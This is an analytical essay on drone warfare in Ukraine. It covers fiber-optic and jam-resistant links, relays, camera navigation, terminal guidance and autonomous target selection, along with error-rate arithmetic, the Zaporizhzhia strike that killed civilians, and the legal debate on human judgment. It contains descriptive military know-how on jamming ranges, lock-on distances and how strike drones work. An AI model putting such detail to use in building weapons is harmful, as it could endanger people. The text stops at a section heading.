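- By September 2026, fiber drones made up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces.

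There is some evidence that fiber drones affect battles. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there, though the drones were only one cause.

The weight of the fiber-optic spool reduces the explosives a drone can carry and makes it less agile. The cable also catches on trees. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly to avoid this that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Watling adds that the enemy can still find and strike the pilots, including those who use fiber. As both sides hunt for pilots, the pilots have to move back, so their drones can't reach as far past the front.

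The price of fiber is also volatile. It rose two- to sixfold before April 2026, which put fixed-price contracts at risk. Ukraine then let manufacturers adjust their prices, and deliveries continued.

Most drones in each army are still controlled by radio, according to estimates for the army as a whole. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that fiber-optic control made the contest between jammers and drones obsolete.

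### Radio links that resist jamming

Radio links have improved too. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes visiting the workshop of a Ukrainian drone strike unit in January 2026, where his team found the control links "remarkably resistant to Russian jamming." The unit's radios run adapted civilian software and hop between frequencies in a sequence that the transmitter and receiver share. They show the pilot where the jamming is, change channels automatically and use more than one receiver. An enemy who worked out the sequence could in theory send false commands, but Russian jammers mostly transmit noise over wide bands.

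The video feed is the part of a drone's link most vulnerable to jamming. Schwennesen reports that Russian crews on high ground well behind the front try to blind the pilot by filling the screen with static. The height probably helps their signal reach the pilot's receiver, which would otherwise be out of sight behind Ukrainian lines.

Video is also harder to protect than commands because it contains much more data. A radio that sends a hundredth of the data at the same power can put 100 times as much energy into each bit, so it can tolerate roughly 100 times more jamming. Ukrainian engineers have responded by moving video to unusual frequencies, including some above 7 gigahertz, and by hiding it among satellite traffic. Digital video is more resilient but costs more and arrives later. Schwennesen compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a drone travels about 30 cm in the shorter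 delay and 1.7 meters in the longer one, which could be enough to miss a doorway.

A delay like that matters to a pilot steering a drone, but hardly matters to someone who only has to approve a target from a snapshot, as Scharre suggested for CODE. If jamming makes a drone impossible to fly by hand but still lets a snapshot through, that is a good reason to automate the steering, but a poor one for automating the choice of target.

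Schwennesen's account is encouraging, but he visited an elite unit with its own engineers, clearly admires them, and gives no count of drones lost. Jajcay's team, with much cheaper equipment, could hardly fly under jamming. Both reports can be true, since a good radio may get through jamming that defeats a cheap one.

Directional antennas also help, because they concentrate the operator's signal toward the drone and pick up less from other directions. One of Molloy's interviewees uses modified antennas and signal boosters to fly quadcopters as far as 15 km, with luck and if nobody is jamming. Their off-the-shelf range is 3 km. In free space, five times the distance takes 25 times the radiated power. In the earlier example, where a drone flies toward an equally powerful jammer 10 km away, that much extra power would keep the link working until the drone was about 600 meters from the jammer,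 instead of 2.4 km.

The drone would still lose contact before impact, though for a much shorter time. Directional antennas also help less with video, because the operator's antenna has to point at the drone, and a jammer beside the target is in nearly the same direction.

### Relays, phone networks and satellites

A relay aircraft carries the signal past hills and brings the transmitter closer to the drone, so the enemy needs more power to jam it. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* that motherships for FPV drones were becoming more common by November 2025, as operators looked for brief gaps in the jamming. Molloy describes a Russian version in which a fixed-wing Molniya drone carries a small quadcopter to a release point.

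A relay is also one more aircraft to buy and protect. Watling advises armies to expect steady losses of the reconnaissance drones that often also serve as relays. The teams operating these drones have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so they can't move quickly when the enemy locates them.

Some drones connect through ordinary mobile phone networks instead. This costs little, and an enemy may hesitate to jam a network its own side uses. Schwennesen gives the example of Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked targets deep inside Russia. But the network's operator can restrict or switch off the service once it knows what is happening.

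Satellite links reach much farther, and pilots far from the front can use them. But a company or a foreign government can cut them off without any jamming. SpaceX blocked Russian users of its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine on February 1, 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* finds that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. Ukraine had a similar problem in October, when restrictions on U.S. satellite services exposed how much it relied on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

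Kostiuk and colleagues recommend combining several satellite and ground networks and planning on the assumption that connections will normally be poor. This is expensive to organize, but it forces an enemy to break several links at once.

### Whether armies chose fiber or autonomy

Fiber and onboard autonomy are hard to compare in numbers because nobody seems to publish a count of drones that can act without a link. Many FPV drones now have software that can follow a target, but production figures don't list them separately. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes progress in partial autonomy, mostly for aircraft, and calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Kostiuk and colleagues likewise found that people kept control of lethal decisions. They report Ukrainian drones attacking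 in coordinated groups of three to eight, far smaller than a large swarm.

Long-range drones, many of which navigate by themselves, offer a rough comparison. Molloy counts about 30,000 Ukrainian deep-strike sorties in 2025, or one for around every 12 fiber drones the military received. Even this ratio overstates autonomy, since people had chosen the destinations of most of the long-range drones in advance.

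Within the range of their cables, fiber-optic drones gave both armies an alternative to autonomy under jamming, and both bought them by the hundreds of thousands. This is strong evidence against the claim that jamming forces an army to let drones choose targets, at least in a war fought mostly within 25 km of the front.

Watling's interviewees kept their video feed whenever they could because automatic target locking made most of their attacks less effective. This doesn't show that commanders would prefer a human pilot if the software were better, and the interviewees might choose differently in two years. Jamming has already led to some autonomy. Molloy describes manufacturers adding both fiber-optic cables and terminal guidance to FPV drones in response.

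Fiber-optic control also keeps improving. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russian forces stepped up their use of Molniya drones on fiber in November 2026. These fixed-wing drones can carry heavier spools than quadcopters can, so a person may be able to keep control over longer distances.

### Long-range operations against a major military

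DARPA designed CODE for much longer distances than these. If the target is 500 km away, even the longest reported fiber covers only 13 percent of the route.

Relays could cover the distance in theory, but they would be vulnerable. Over smooth ground, an aircraft at 10,000 meters has a radio line of sight to a drone at 50 meters from about 440 km away, but an enemy radar could detect the aircraft from just as far away. If the relays stay at 100 meters to hide, they can be only about 80 km apart, so a 500 km route would need around six of them, and losing any one could break the chain.

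Flying low may not protect relay aircraft. Watling and Reynolds report that a Russian surface-to-air missile shot down a Ukrainian aircraft that was 150 km away and flying below 50 feet. A small relay drone is harder to detect than a crewed aircraft and cheaper to lose, but every drone in a chain of six would have to survive the whole mission.

The remaining option is satellites, but a major military could jam them or attack them or their ground stations. The war in Ukraine has shown how much depends on the provider's cooperation, but it offers much less evidence about how a satellite network would withstand a full effort to destroy it. One of Molloy's interviewees warns against applying the same drone lessons to every battlefield and mentions the Pacific as one that might differ.

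The alternatives to autonomy get weaker with distance, but a drone can still hit a fixed target without a communications link and without choosing the target itself. Ukraine's long-range crews plan each route in advance around terrain and air defenses. By Molloy's account, they hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026, taking nearly 40 percent of the country's primary refining capacity offline.

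Most of the drones in these attacks probably never reach their targets. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a RUSI estimate for the 10 percent figure and notes that an attack on a well-defended target often takes more than 100 drones along one axis. The 10 percent figure reflects all causes of failure, so it doesn't show how many drones jamming stopped, and smarter target selection wouldn't protect drones from missiles.

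Moving targets are the difficult case, and the Starlink cutoff is the closest thing to an experiment on them. Russia had used Starlink for long-range strikes on Ukrainian logistics, and its attacks at those ranges suffered when it lost the link. It then looked for replacements. It also had mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to each other, and improved motherships, both of which it had been working on since late 2025. Russia's efforts to restore these strikes therefore went at least partly into keeping its operators connected, though it may also have been working on autonomy.

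The argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary is strongest for a drone that hunts moving targets hundreds of kilometers behind the front, against an enemy who can shoot down relays and disrupt satellites. Even then, the drone would need to act alone only if it could not send a single image to an operator and receive a reply before the target left.

### Other reasons to want autonomy

Militaries would have reasons to want autonomy even without jamming. DARPA wanted one person to command six or more drones. Ukraine's military wants to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in fighting, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and it is short of recruits. Drone pilots are also a priority target for the enemy, and a drone that needs less piloting could put fewer pilots in danger.

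Speed is another motive for autonomy. Kostiuk and colleagues think the main value of AI in the war so far has been faster decisions, because software can sort through drone video and satellite images before a commander looks at them. They expect the advantage to go to whoever can attack within seconds of detecting a target.

Scale is another possible reason for autonomy. Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones in 2026, and Watling saw operators who could find far more targets than they could hit. If a shortage of pilots limits the number of attacks, software that lets each pilot handle several drones would raise it. The software might also save money, but comparing costs requires knowing how often it misses. For example, a drone that hits one time in ten costs more per hit than one that costs four times as much and hits half the time.

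These motives predict different patterns of adoption:

| Main motive | Where autonomy should spread first | Effect of a cheap, reliable link |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | On radio drones in heavily jammed areas, especially beyond the reach of fiber | Demand for autonomy falls sharply |
| Fewer operators | Wherever pilots are scarce, even on fiber drones | Demand continues, and each pilot handles more drones |
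| Speed | In air defense and other tasks where people react too slowly | Demand hardly changes |
| Cost and scale | Wherever software costs less per hit than pilots and links | Demand depends on the prices |

The evidence so far is mixed. Some FPV pilots use automatic locking mainly when they lose their video, which fits the jamming explanation well. The rush to buy fiber also fits, since fiber-optic drones still need one pilot each and so don't reduce crews. Ukraine's decision to pay more for fiber when the price jumped suggests that commanders valued a secure link, not just a low price.

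The push to make interceptor drones autonomous seems better explained by speed and a shortage of skilled pilots than by jamming. These small drones crash into enemy drones or otherwise bring them down, often over Ukrainian-held territory. In March 2026 Ukrainian pilots made the first confirmed interceptions by remote control, and by April the defense minister was expanding a system that lets them work from Kyiv, Lviv or even abroad. Yet one of Molloy's interviewees, whose brigade uses 14 types of interceptor, said all the manufacturers were working toward full autonomy. Interceptors can still lose their links, however, as Ukraine's trouble with satellite services shows.

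CODE doesn't fit into one row, because the same software was supposed to cope with jamming and reduce crews. Better evidence would come from how militaries use such software once they have it. If jamming is their main reason for using it, they would probably let drones act alone only after the link fails, and the number of pilots per drone would stay about the same. If they also turn on autonomous attacks when the link is good, or put target-selection software on fiber drones, they must want more from it than protection against jamming. In that case, better radios would do little to keep people involved in each strike.

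## What a drone that is cut off must decide for itself

A drone that has lost every link may still have to navigate, follow a marked target or search for a new one. Engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have built software for all three tasks. Only searching requires the drone to choose what to attack, so the case for letting it choose depends on the missions that would fail if it could not.

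### Navigating by camera

Terrain matching can replace satellite navigation. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route into the drone's computer. In flight, a camera photographs the ground, and software searches the stored images for the same arrangement of roads, rivers and field edges. The best match gives the drone's position, the autopilot corrects the course, and the process repeats.

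The software only has to search a small part of the map, because the inertial sensors already supply a rough position. If they drift by 1 percent of the distance flown, the estimate is off by about 100 meters after 10 km, and the software only has to check a few hundred meters of map around it. Each good match resets the error, which would otherwise grow to 5 km over a 500 km flight.

The camera doesn't use radio, so jamming and false satellite signals don't affect it. Axe (2026), in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves*, credits American industry with pioneering the method decades ago.

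Ukraine's long-range drones depend heavily on this kind of navigation, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that mostly covers 2024. To reach targets inside Russia, they must cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the border and then follow routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. But people make the important decisions about these attacks. One drone, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, and one of its operators described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission. The Lyutyi flies parts of the route by itself, but its final approach is mostly manual, even when the target is more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials wouldn't tell CSIS how the operators stay in contact with the drones.

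Camera navigation fails when there is too little to see. Skydio, a U.S. drone maker, uses a related method that estimates movement from one camera frame to the next. At first it worked only below 30 meters, because from higher up the camera could make out too few distinct features on the ground. Skydio has since raised the limit to 300 meters. Fog, snow and darkness remain a problem for ordinary cameras.

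For a bridge or a refinery, good navigation is nearly all the autonomy a cut-off drone needs.

### Finishing an attack on a marked target

Vehicles are harder to hit because they may move while the drone is on its way. Terminal guidance handles this during the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the video, places a marker over it and flips a switch. A computer then follows the target from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. All the computing happens on the drone, so tracking continues if the link drops.

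The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this that costs about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck and another controlled the flight, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that another system, the VGI-9, is among the most widely used. It warns the pilot when jamming drowns out the signal. The pilot can then switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. After the pilot marks a target, the drone needs no more instructions, although the pilot can still adjust its path slightly if the link works.

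Euromaidan Press describes an intercepted video that shows the moment of human decision. At 56 seconds, the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking," and the drone needs no further input from the pilot.

A pilot with a working link can call off an attack until the drone hits its target. WhoWhatWhy watched a Fourth Law test in which a drone locked onto an old Lada car and the operator aborted the attack just before impact to save the car for the next round. If the link had failed after the lock, the drone would have destroyed the car.

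*Ukranian Drones*, an account of autonomous features in the war during 2025, describes a crew whose link to a drone called a Bumblebee failed as it attacked a warehouse in Borysivka. The drone kept correcting its heading and speed and exploded against an outside wall, after human-piloted drones had missed. It isn't clear whether the attack harmed any Russian soldiers.

Terminal guidance can be enough if the pilot can mark the target before the drone enters the jamming. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognize a target has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 meters. A pilot who locks on from 1 km away therefore no longer needs the link when the drone reaches the jamming. At 100 km/h, the drone hits the target 36 seconds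 after the pilot's decision.

A more powerful jammer can open a gap between the point where the link fails and the point where a lock becomes possible. In the earlier example of an operator and an equally powerful jammer 10 km apart, the link failed 2.4 km from the jammer. If the target is beside the jammer and the drone can only lock on from 1 km, it must fly 1.4 km while nobody can mark a target. Cruise control would keep it flying, but the link would still be down when it came within lock-on range. An antenna that kept the link working to within 600 meters of the jammer would close the gap. So would software that picks the target itself, which is one reason engineers find it attractive.

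### What terminal guidance has achieved

The most quoted results come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation on the final approach raises the success rate of attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. It also reports that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a hit takes about eight attempts on average at a 12 percent success rate and fewer than two at 75 percent. Both may well come from the same estimate, so the second adds little evidence.

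The improvement depends a lot on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher. The numbers come from interviews, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software, so they may partly reflect crews saving the better drones for the better opportunities.

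Watling's interviewees were much less favorable, saying that automatic locking made most of their attacks less effective. The two accounts may rest on different definitions of success. The software can usually hit a tank but can't reliably hit the thin armor at its rear, where an expert pilot would aim. A drone that explodes against the front of a tank may therefore count as a success in one account and a wasted drone in the other.

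The makers' figures describe performance under good conditions and don't show how often the systems succeed in combat. The VGI-9 is supposed to hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, has a module that reportedly locks on from 1 km, can operate autonomously up to 3 km away, and hits targets moving at up to 64 km/h with a precision of about 90 cm.

Few drones had any of these capabilities at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Terminal guidance has since become common, but Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, *NYT* (2026), reports that until that summer the armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that operators had already chosen.

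### Finding a target that nobody has marked

Target recognition adds the ability to find something worth attacking. The software detects objects in the camera image, classifies each one, for example as a tank, a truck or a person, and then tracks it. It learns to do this from many images that people have labeled. ZIR's software has categories for infantry, artillery, armored vehicles and tanks, and for civilian cars and minivans.

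Automatic target detection can help a person who still makes the decision. In *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report, Martyshchenko quotes a speaker who is delighted that the AI can detect a target a kilometer away and draw a square around it when the operator may not even see it. But an operator who approves a target he can't make out is mostly trusting the software.

Going from recognizing targets to selecting them takes very little new technology. If the software already draws a square around a truck, its designers only have to let it start the attack without waiting for the pilot. According to CSIS, ZIR's module can already carry out a mission to find and destroy targets inside a given zone without communications.

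LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") relays how Ukraine's Khartiia brigade describes its Bumblebee drones, which come from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The brigade says the AI helps the drone pick out a particular target from a stored database, lock on and steer to impact. The drone can do this with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

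Ukraine's defense ministry has described a more complete sequence for its "middle strike" drones, which attack Russian supply lines up to 200 km behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, and the onboard computer then takes over navigation and targeting. It matches the ground to satellite images, looks for military equipment, marks a valid target when it finds one, and dives. The ministry doesn't mention anyone confirming the target after the handover. If nobody does, the software chooses what to attack within the area the operator picked.

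That would be a big change from 2024, when CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack. The ministry may just have left a confirmation step out of its description. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, has said Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Russia has been testing such systems too. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found that the Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Their onboard Nvidia computer, which costs a few hundred dollars, held images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognize.

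Investigators think an operator programmed a Russian drone to fly to a gas station, where its software would pick the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone was looking for propane tanks but failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

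These findings come from one side in the war. But New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

Meduza and Ruberry (2026) both call the drone fully autonomous in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. That is true of the flight, but a person had apparently chosen the gas station, so the software only had to choose an object there.

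This case is a poor fit for the usual argument that jamming drives autonomy. The drone had no communications link, so nobody could have called off the attack even without jamming. If its designers were worried about jamming, they solved the problem by giving up communication, which also meant that the drone sent out no radio signals for defenders to detect.

The gas station was a fixed target, so Russia could have loaded the coordinates of its tanks before launch and let the drone navigate to them. Target recognition may have improved the drone's aim, but the mission didn't depend on it. The deaths are also weak evidence of how well the software recognizes targets, because the problem was apparently with how the drone flew.

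McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet fill the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be fighting within a few years.

### Moving targets

The best argument for letting a cut-off drone select its target is that the target may have moved. Suppose a scout spots a military truck, and a drone that has lost its link reaches the spot ten minutes later. At 60 km/h, the truck can be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometers. A drone flying at 100 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 500 meters wide can search 50 square kilometers an hour. It would need more than six hours to cover the whole area, and the truck would keep moving during the search.

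The search is much easier if the truck stayed on a known straight road, because the drone then has only 20 km to search, 10 km in each direction, and can fly that distance in 12 minutes. Arriving soon after the sighting helps even more. After one minute, the truck is at most 1 km away, about the distance at which current software can recognize it.

Even if the drone finds a truck, it usually can't tell whether it is the one the scout saw. The same problem arose with the convoy under Directive 3000.09. The drone can't rely on terminal guidance instead of selecting the target itself, because nobody is in contact to mark the truck.

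A cut-off drone can't do some missions without selecting its own target. There may be fewer of these missions than the argument suggests, because people can sometimes keep control over long distances. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disputes the common description of long-range drones as cheap cruise missiles. It points to drones that provide a continuous view of the area and let an operator retask them in flight.

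A drone can also find a target and leave the strike to another weapon. In a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone from the U.S. company Shield AI took off about 40 km behind the front and flew another 95 km into contested territory. There it located a battery of mobile Buk missile launchers and sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian forces hit the battery with HIMARS rockets. The V-BAT had earlier passed a test against seven powerful jammers at once.

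This was a single demonstration, with the company's engineers on hand, and the drone could still communicate. If jamming had blocked its report, the Buks would have survived. A commander facing such jamming must choose between losing the target and trusting the software, so the software's error rate matters.

### How often the software would choose wrongly

Suppose a drone searches a district with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. Its software detects 95 percent of the military trucks and mistakes only 1 percent of the civilian trucks for military ones. These illustrative numbers would describe fairly good software. On average, it would correctly identify 9.5 military trucks and misidentify 10 civilian trucks as military.

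The share of identifications that are correct is:

correct share = (detection rate × military trucks) / (detection rate × military trucks + false-alarm rate × civilian trucks)

About 49 percent of the software's matches (9.5 / 19.5) are real targets. The software is right about 99 percent of the civilian trucks, but there are 100 times as many trucks as targets, so the trucks it misidentifies outnumber the targets it finds. A single-use drone that attacks the first match it finds would hit a civilian truck about half the time.

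Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Situation | Military trucks identified | Civilian trucks misidentified | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Only 20 civilian trucks in the area | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| Camouflage halves the detection rate | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| An operator reviews each match, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistakes | 8.55 | 1 | 90% |

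The same software could therefore be fairly safe near the front, where most civilians have left, and very unsafe on a highway 150 km behind it. This is a problem for the argument from moving targets, which is strongest far behind the front, where civilian traffic is also likely to be heavier. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 to keep mistakes to one in every 100 identifications.

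The last row shows that, with a working link, even an operator who is far from perfect can remove most of the mistakes while giving up about one military truck.

When no operator is available, a second drone could catch some of the first one's mistakes. If both must agree and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and about 99 percent of identifications are correct. But two drones that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller and might be negligible. If a farm truck looks military to one, it will probably look military to the other, even from a different angle.

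A confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. In DARPA's video, the software displayed 90 percent confidence that it had found an SA-12. That figure is the probability of a real SA-12 only if the calculation accounted for how rare SA-12s are compared with everything that resembles them.

Real error rates are hard to find. CSIS's figures for ZIR cover range, speed and precision, but not how often it would mistake a minivan for a military vehicle. CSIS does give a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound, but it isn't clear what this is a percentage of. If it is the share of alarms that are false, Zvook's alarms are very reliable. But if it is the share of harmless sounds that set off an alarm, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because cars and birds are much more common than cruise missiles.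 Anyone buying a drone that selects targets would need to know what its error rate is a percentage of.

### Camouflage, decoys and bad weather

Any error rate also depends on the test conditions. An enemy who can jam a drone's link can usually also change what its camera records. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and CSIS reports that these confuse recognition software as well as people. In the same study, CSIS reports that AI counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. Both findings could be true if the software does well against tricks that were in its training images and badly against new ones.

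Ukraine's defense ministry claims that its middle-strike drones can tell real equipment from decoys by comparing shape, surface texture and heat, Euromaidan Press reports. Using several clues makes sense, since an inflatable tank has no warm engine but an enemy could put a heater inside it. However, the ministry hasn't given an error rate and has an obvious interest in making the drones sound reliable.

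Russian troops have responded by painting high-contrast zebra stripes on their vehicles. Experts think the stripes are meant to confuse software trained to recognize vehicles and ordinary camouflage. It's unclear how well they work. If they do work, they protect Russian vehicles but also increase the share of the drone's attacks that hit civilians. As the camouflage row in the table shows, the software finds fewer military trucks but misidentifies just as many civilian ones as before.

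Decoys, by contrast, add false targets. If the enemy puts ten in the district and the software mistakes eight for real targets, the drone has 27.5 identifications to choose from, of which only 9.5 are real. A strike on an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a drone and may hurt nobody, but a strike on the same decoy beside a house could kill the people inside.

Engineers can retrain the software as these tricks appear. A team in Ukraine's defense ministry tests its models on a separate set of images, including tanks in different colors, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets, which can reveal weaknesses before a mission. But collecting new images takes time. For comparison, the Zvook team needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone. Once a drone is cut off, it has to rely on the software it had at takeoff.

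Bad weather can do as much harm as deception. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective, and radar and microphones have their own limits. According to CSIS, clutter in cities can confuse both sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators. Designers can require a high confidence score before the software attacks, but the drone will then miss more real targets and fail more often on the missions that were supposed to justify its autonomy.

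A drone that works well in one setting may also fail in another. Skydio designed its older X2 drone around U.S. military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine, Russian jamming disrupted its communications, cut its range and damaged its reputation. Recognition software faces the same risk as the X2's radio when its designers train and test it under conditions that a capable enemy won't allow.

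## Whether human judgment before launch is enough

A drone that loses communications has to follow the orders it had at takeoff. The commander who gave those orders may have chosen the weapon, the type of target, the area, the time limit and the number of strikes. Supporters of autonomy think these choices count as human judgment over the use of force, even if nobody can contact the drone afterward. Opponents think that judgment has to be based on the facts at the moment of the strike, which the commander can't know half an hour earlier.

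### The case for deciding in advance

The directive's standard for human judgment is "appropriate", which the United States calls a "flexible term" in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. At the talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgment throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States has consistently opposed any fixed threshold.

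The standard for human judgment is worded flexibly, so it doesn't settle whether judgment before launch is enough. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wrote in his 2021 principles for CNAS that the standard is met if the weapon's choice of target is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack." In his view, the weapon may then complete the attack with no further oversight.

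His main argument is that requiring a person to approve every hit can be impractical. One U.S. bomb releases 40 small warheads over a group of armored vehicles, and each warhead finds its own vehicle within seconds, so approving every hit would take 40 operators. He also warns that a general duty to supervise could push commanders toward unguided weapons, which might harm more bystanders. The bomb example works well against a rule that a person must approve every warhead, but it applies less to a drone that searches for half an hour, because an operator would have time to look at a picture if the link worked.

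*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a U.S. Army War College monograph, proposes that the Pentagon put a similar rule into policy. If a trained and certified staff plans a legal attack, that planning would count as the "appropriate" judgment needed to launch. The staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

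Deveraux also argues that a human is always in the loop, since people design every weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. This is true, but by that standard no weapon could ever be outside human control, and a reckless attack would have a human in the loop just as a careful one would. His checklist is more useful because a staff can fill it in well or badly.

### Eighty years of homing weapons

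People who think human judgment before launch is enough point out that militaries have long used weapons that complete an attack on their own. The examples below come from CNAS and Deveraux.

| Weapon | What people chose | Where it looked for a target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fido homing torpedo | A submarine to attack | The water near where it was dropped | In combat from May 1943 |
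| SADARM artillery round | An enemy formation | A circle about 150 meters wide for each warhead | Used in Iraq in 2003 |
| CBU-105 bomb, with 40 warheads | A group of armored vehicles | About 1,500 by 500 feet | Used in Iraq in 2003 |
| CAPTOR mine, which holds a torpedo | A place on the seabed and a type of target | The surrounding water | Fielded in 1979 |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | A direction and estimated distance to a ship | Wherever the ship could have sailed during the missile's flight | Fielded in the early 1980s, never used in combat |
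| LOCAAS loitering weapon | A search area and types of target | 62 square miles after a flight of up to 70 miles; more if the target was closer | Tested, never fielded |

The first three weapons are good precedents for a drone that finishes an attack on a target or group its operator picked, but weaker ones for a drone that searches for its own targets. The CBU-105 covers about 0.07 square kilometers, while LOCAAS could search about 160 even after a long flight, roughly 2,300 times as much. A commander who has just seen a tank column can be fairly sure what is in the smaller area, but not in the larger one.

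The CAPTOR mine waited for its target, so its designers accepted a long gap between the human decision and the attack. But it listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. There were no civilian objects in the deep water where it operated, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were, so the people who placed it could predict what it would attack.

LOCAAS is the closest precedent for the drones in this dispute. The Pentagon developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, which resemble the targets DARPA later had in mind for CODE. It never fielded the weapon because its leaders worried about attacks on the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer missions. According to CNAS, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and created a new vulnerability. For at least one homing weapon, then, the Pentagon didn't consider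 human judgment before launch enough.

Deveraux thinks AI and cheap drones have changed the trade-off since then. Cheap drones make a wasted launch easier to accept, but a mistaken strike is just as harmful to the person it hits. Better recognition software would help prevent such mistakes, though its makers rarely publish error rates.

### What judgment at the moment of force adds

Opponents object to treating a commander's earlier intention as control over the strike. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a campaigners' newsletter on the UN talks, criticizes the 2018 U.S. paper for doing so. The paper assumes that weapons will do what commanders want even without human control over targeting, and it relies on engineering, testing and training to ensure it.

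Even if the engineering works, an order can't include every exception the commander would make. An officer who orders an attack on military trucks along a road doesn't mean a truck that has just picked up wounded civilians. An operator watching the video would understand this without being told. Before launch, someone has to think of the exception, describe it in terms that software can use, and give the drone sensors that can detect it. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Deveraux quotes, argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context, often political, and that programming robots to do this will be very hard.

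A working link doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful." People often accept a machine's suggestions without much thought, especially under stress. This tendency is called automation bias. CNAS cites an analysis of Afghanistan that attributes about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by U.S. forces to mistaken identification of targets, mostly by humans.

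A planning staff with an hour and good maps may think harder about civilians than a tired operator with five seconds. But the operator can see whether a bus is on the road now, which the staff can't tell from knowing how busy the road usually is at noon. Jamming takes away the operator's view, and a more careful plan can only partly replace it.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

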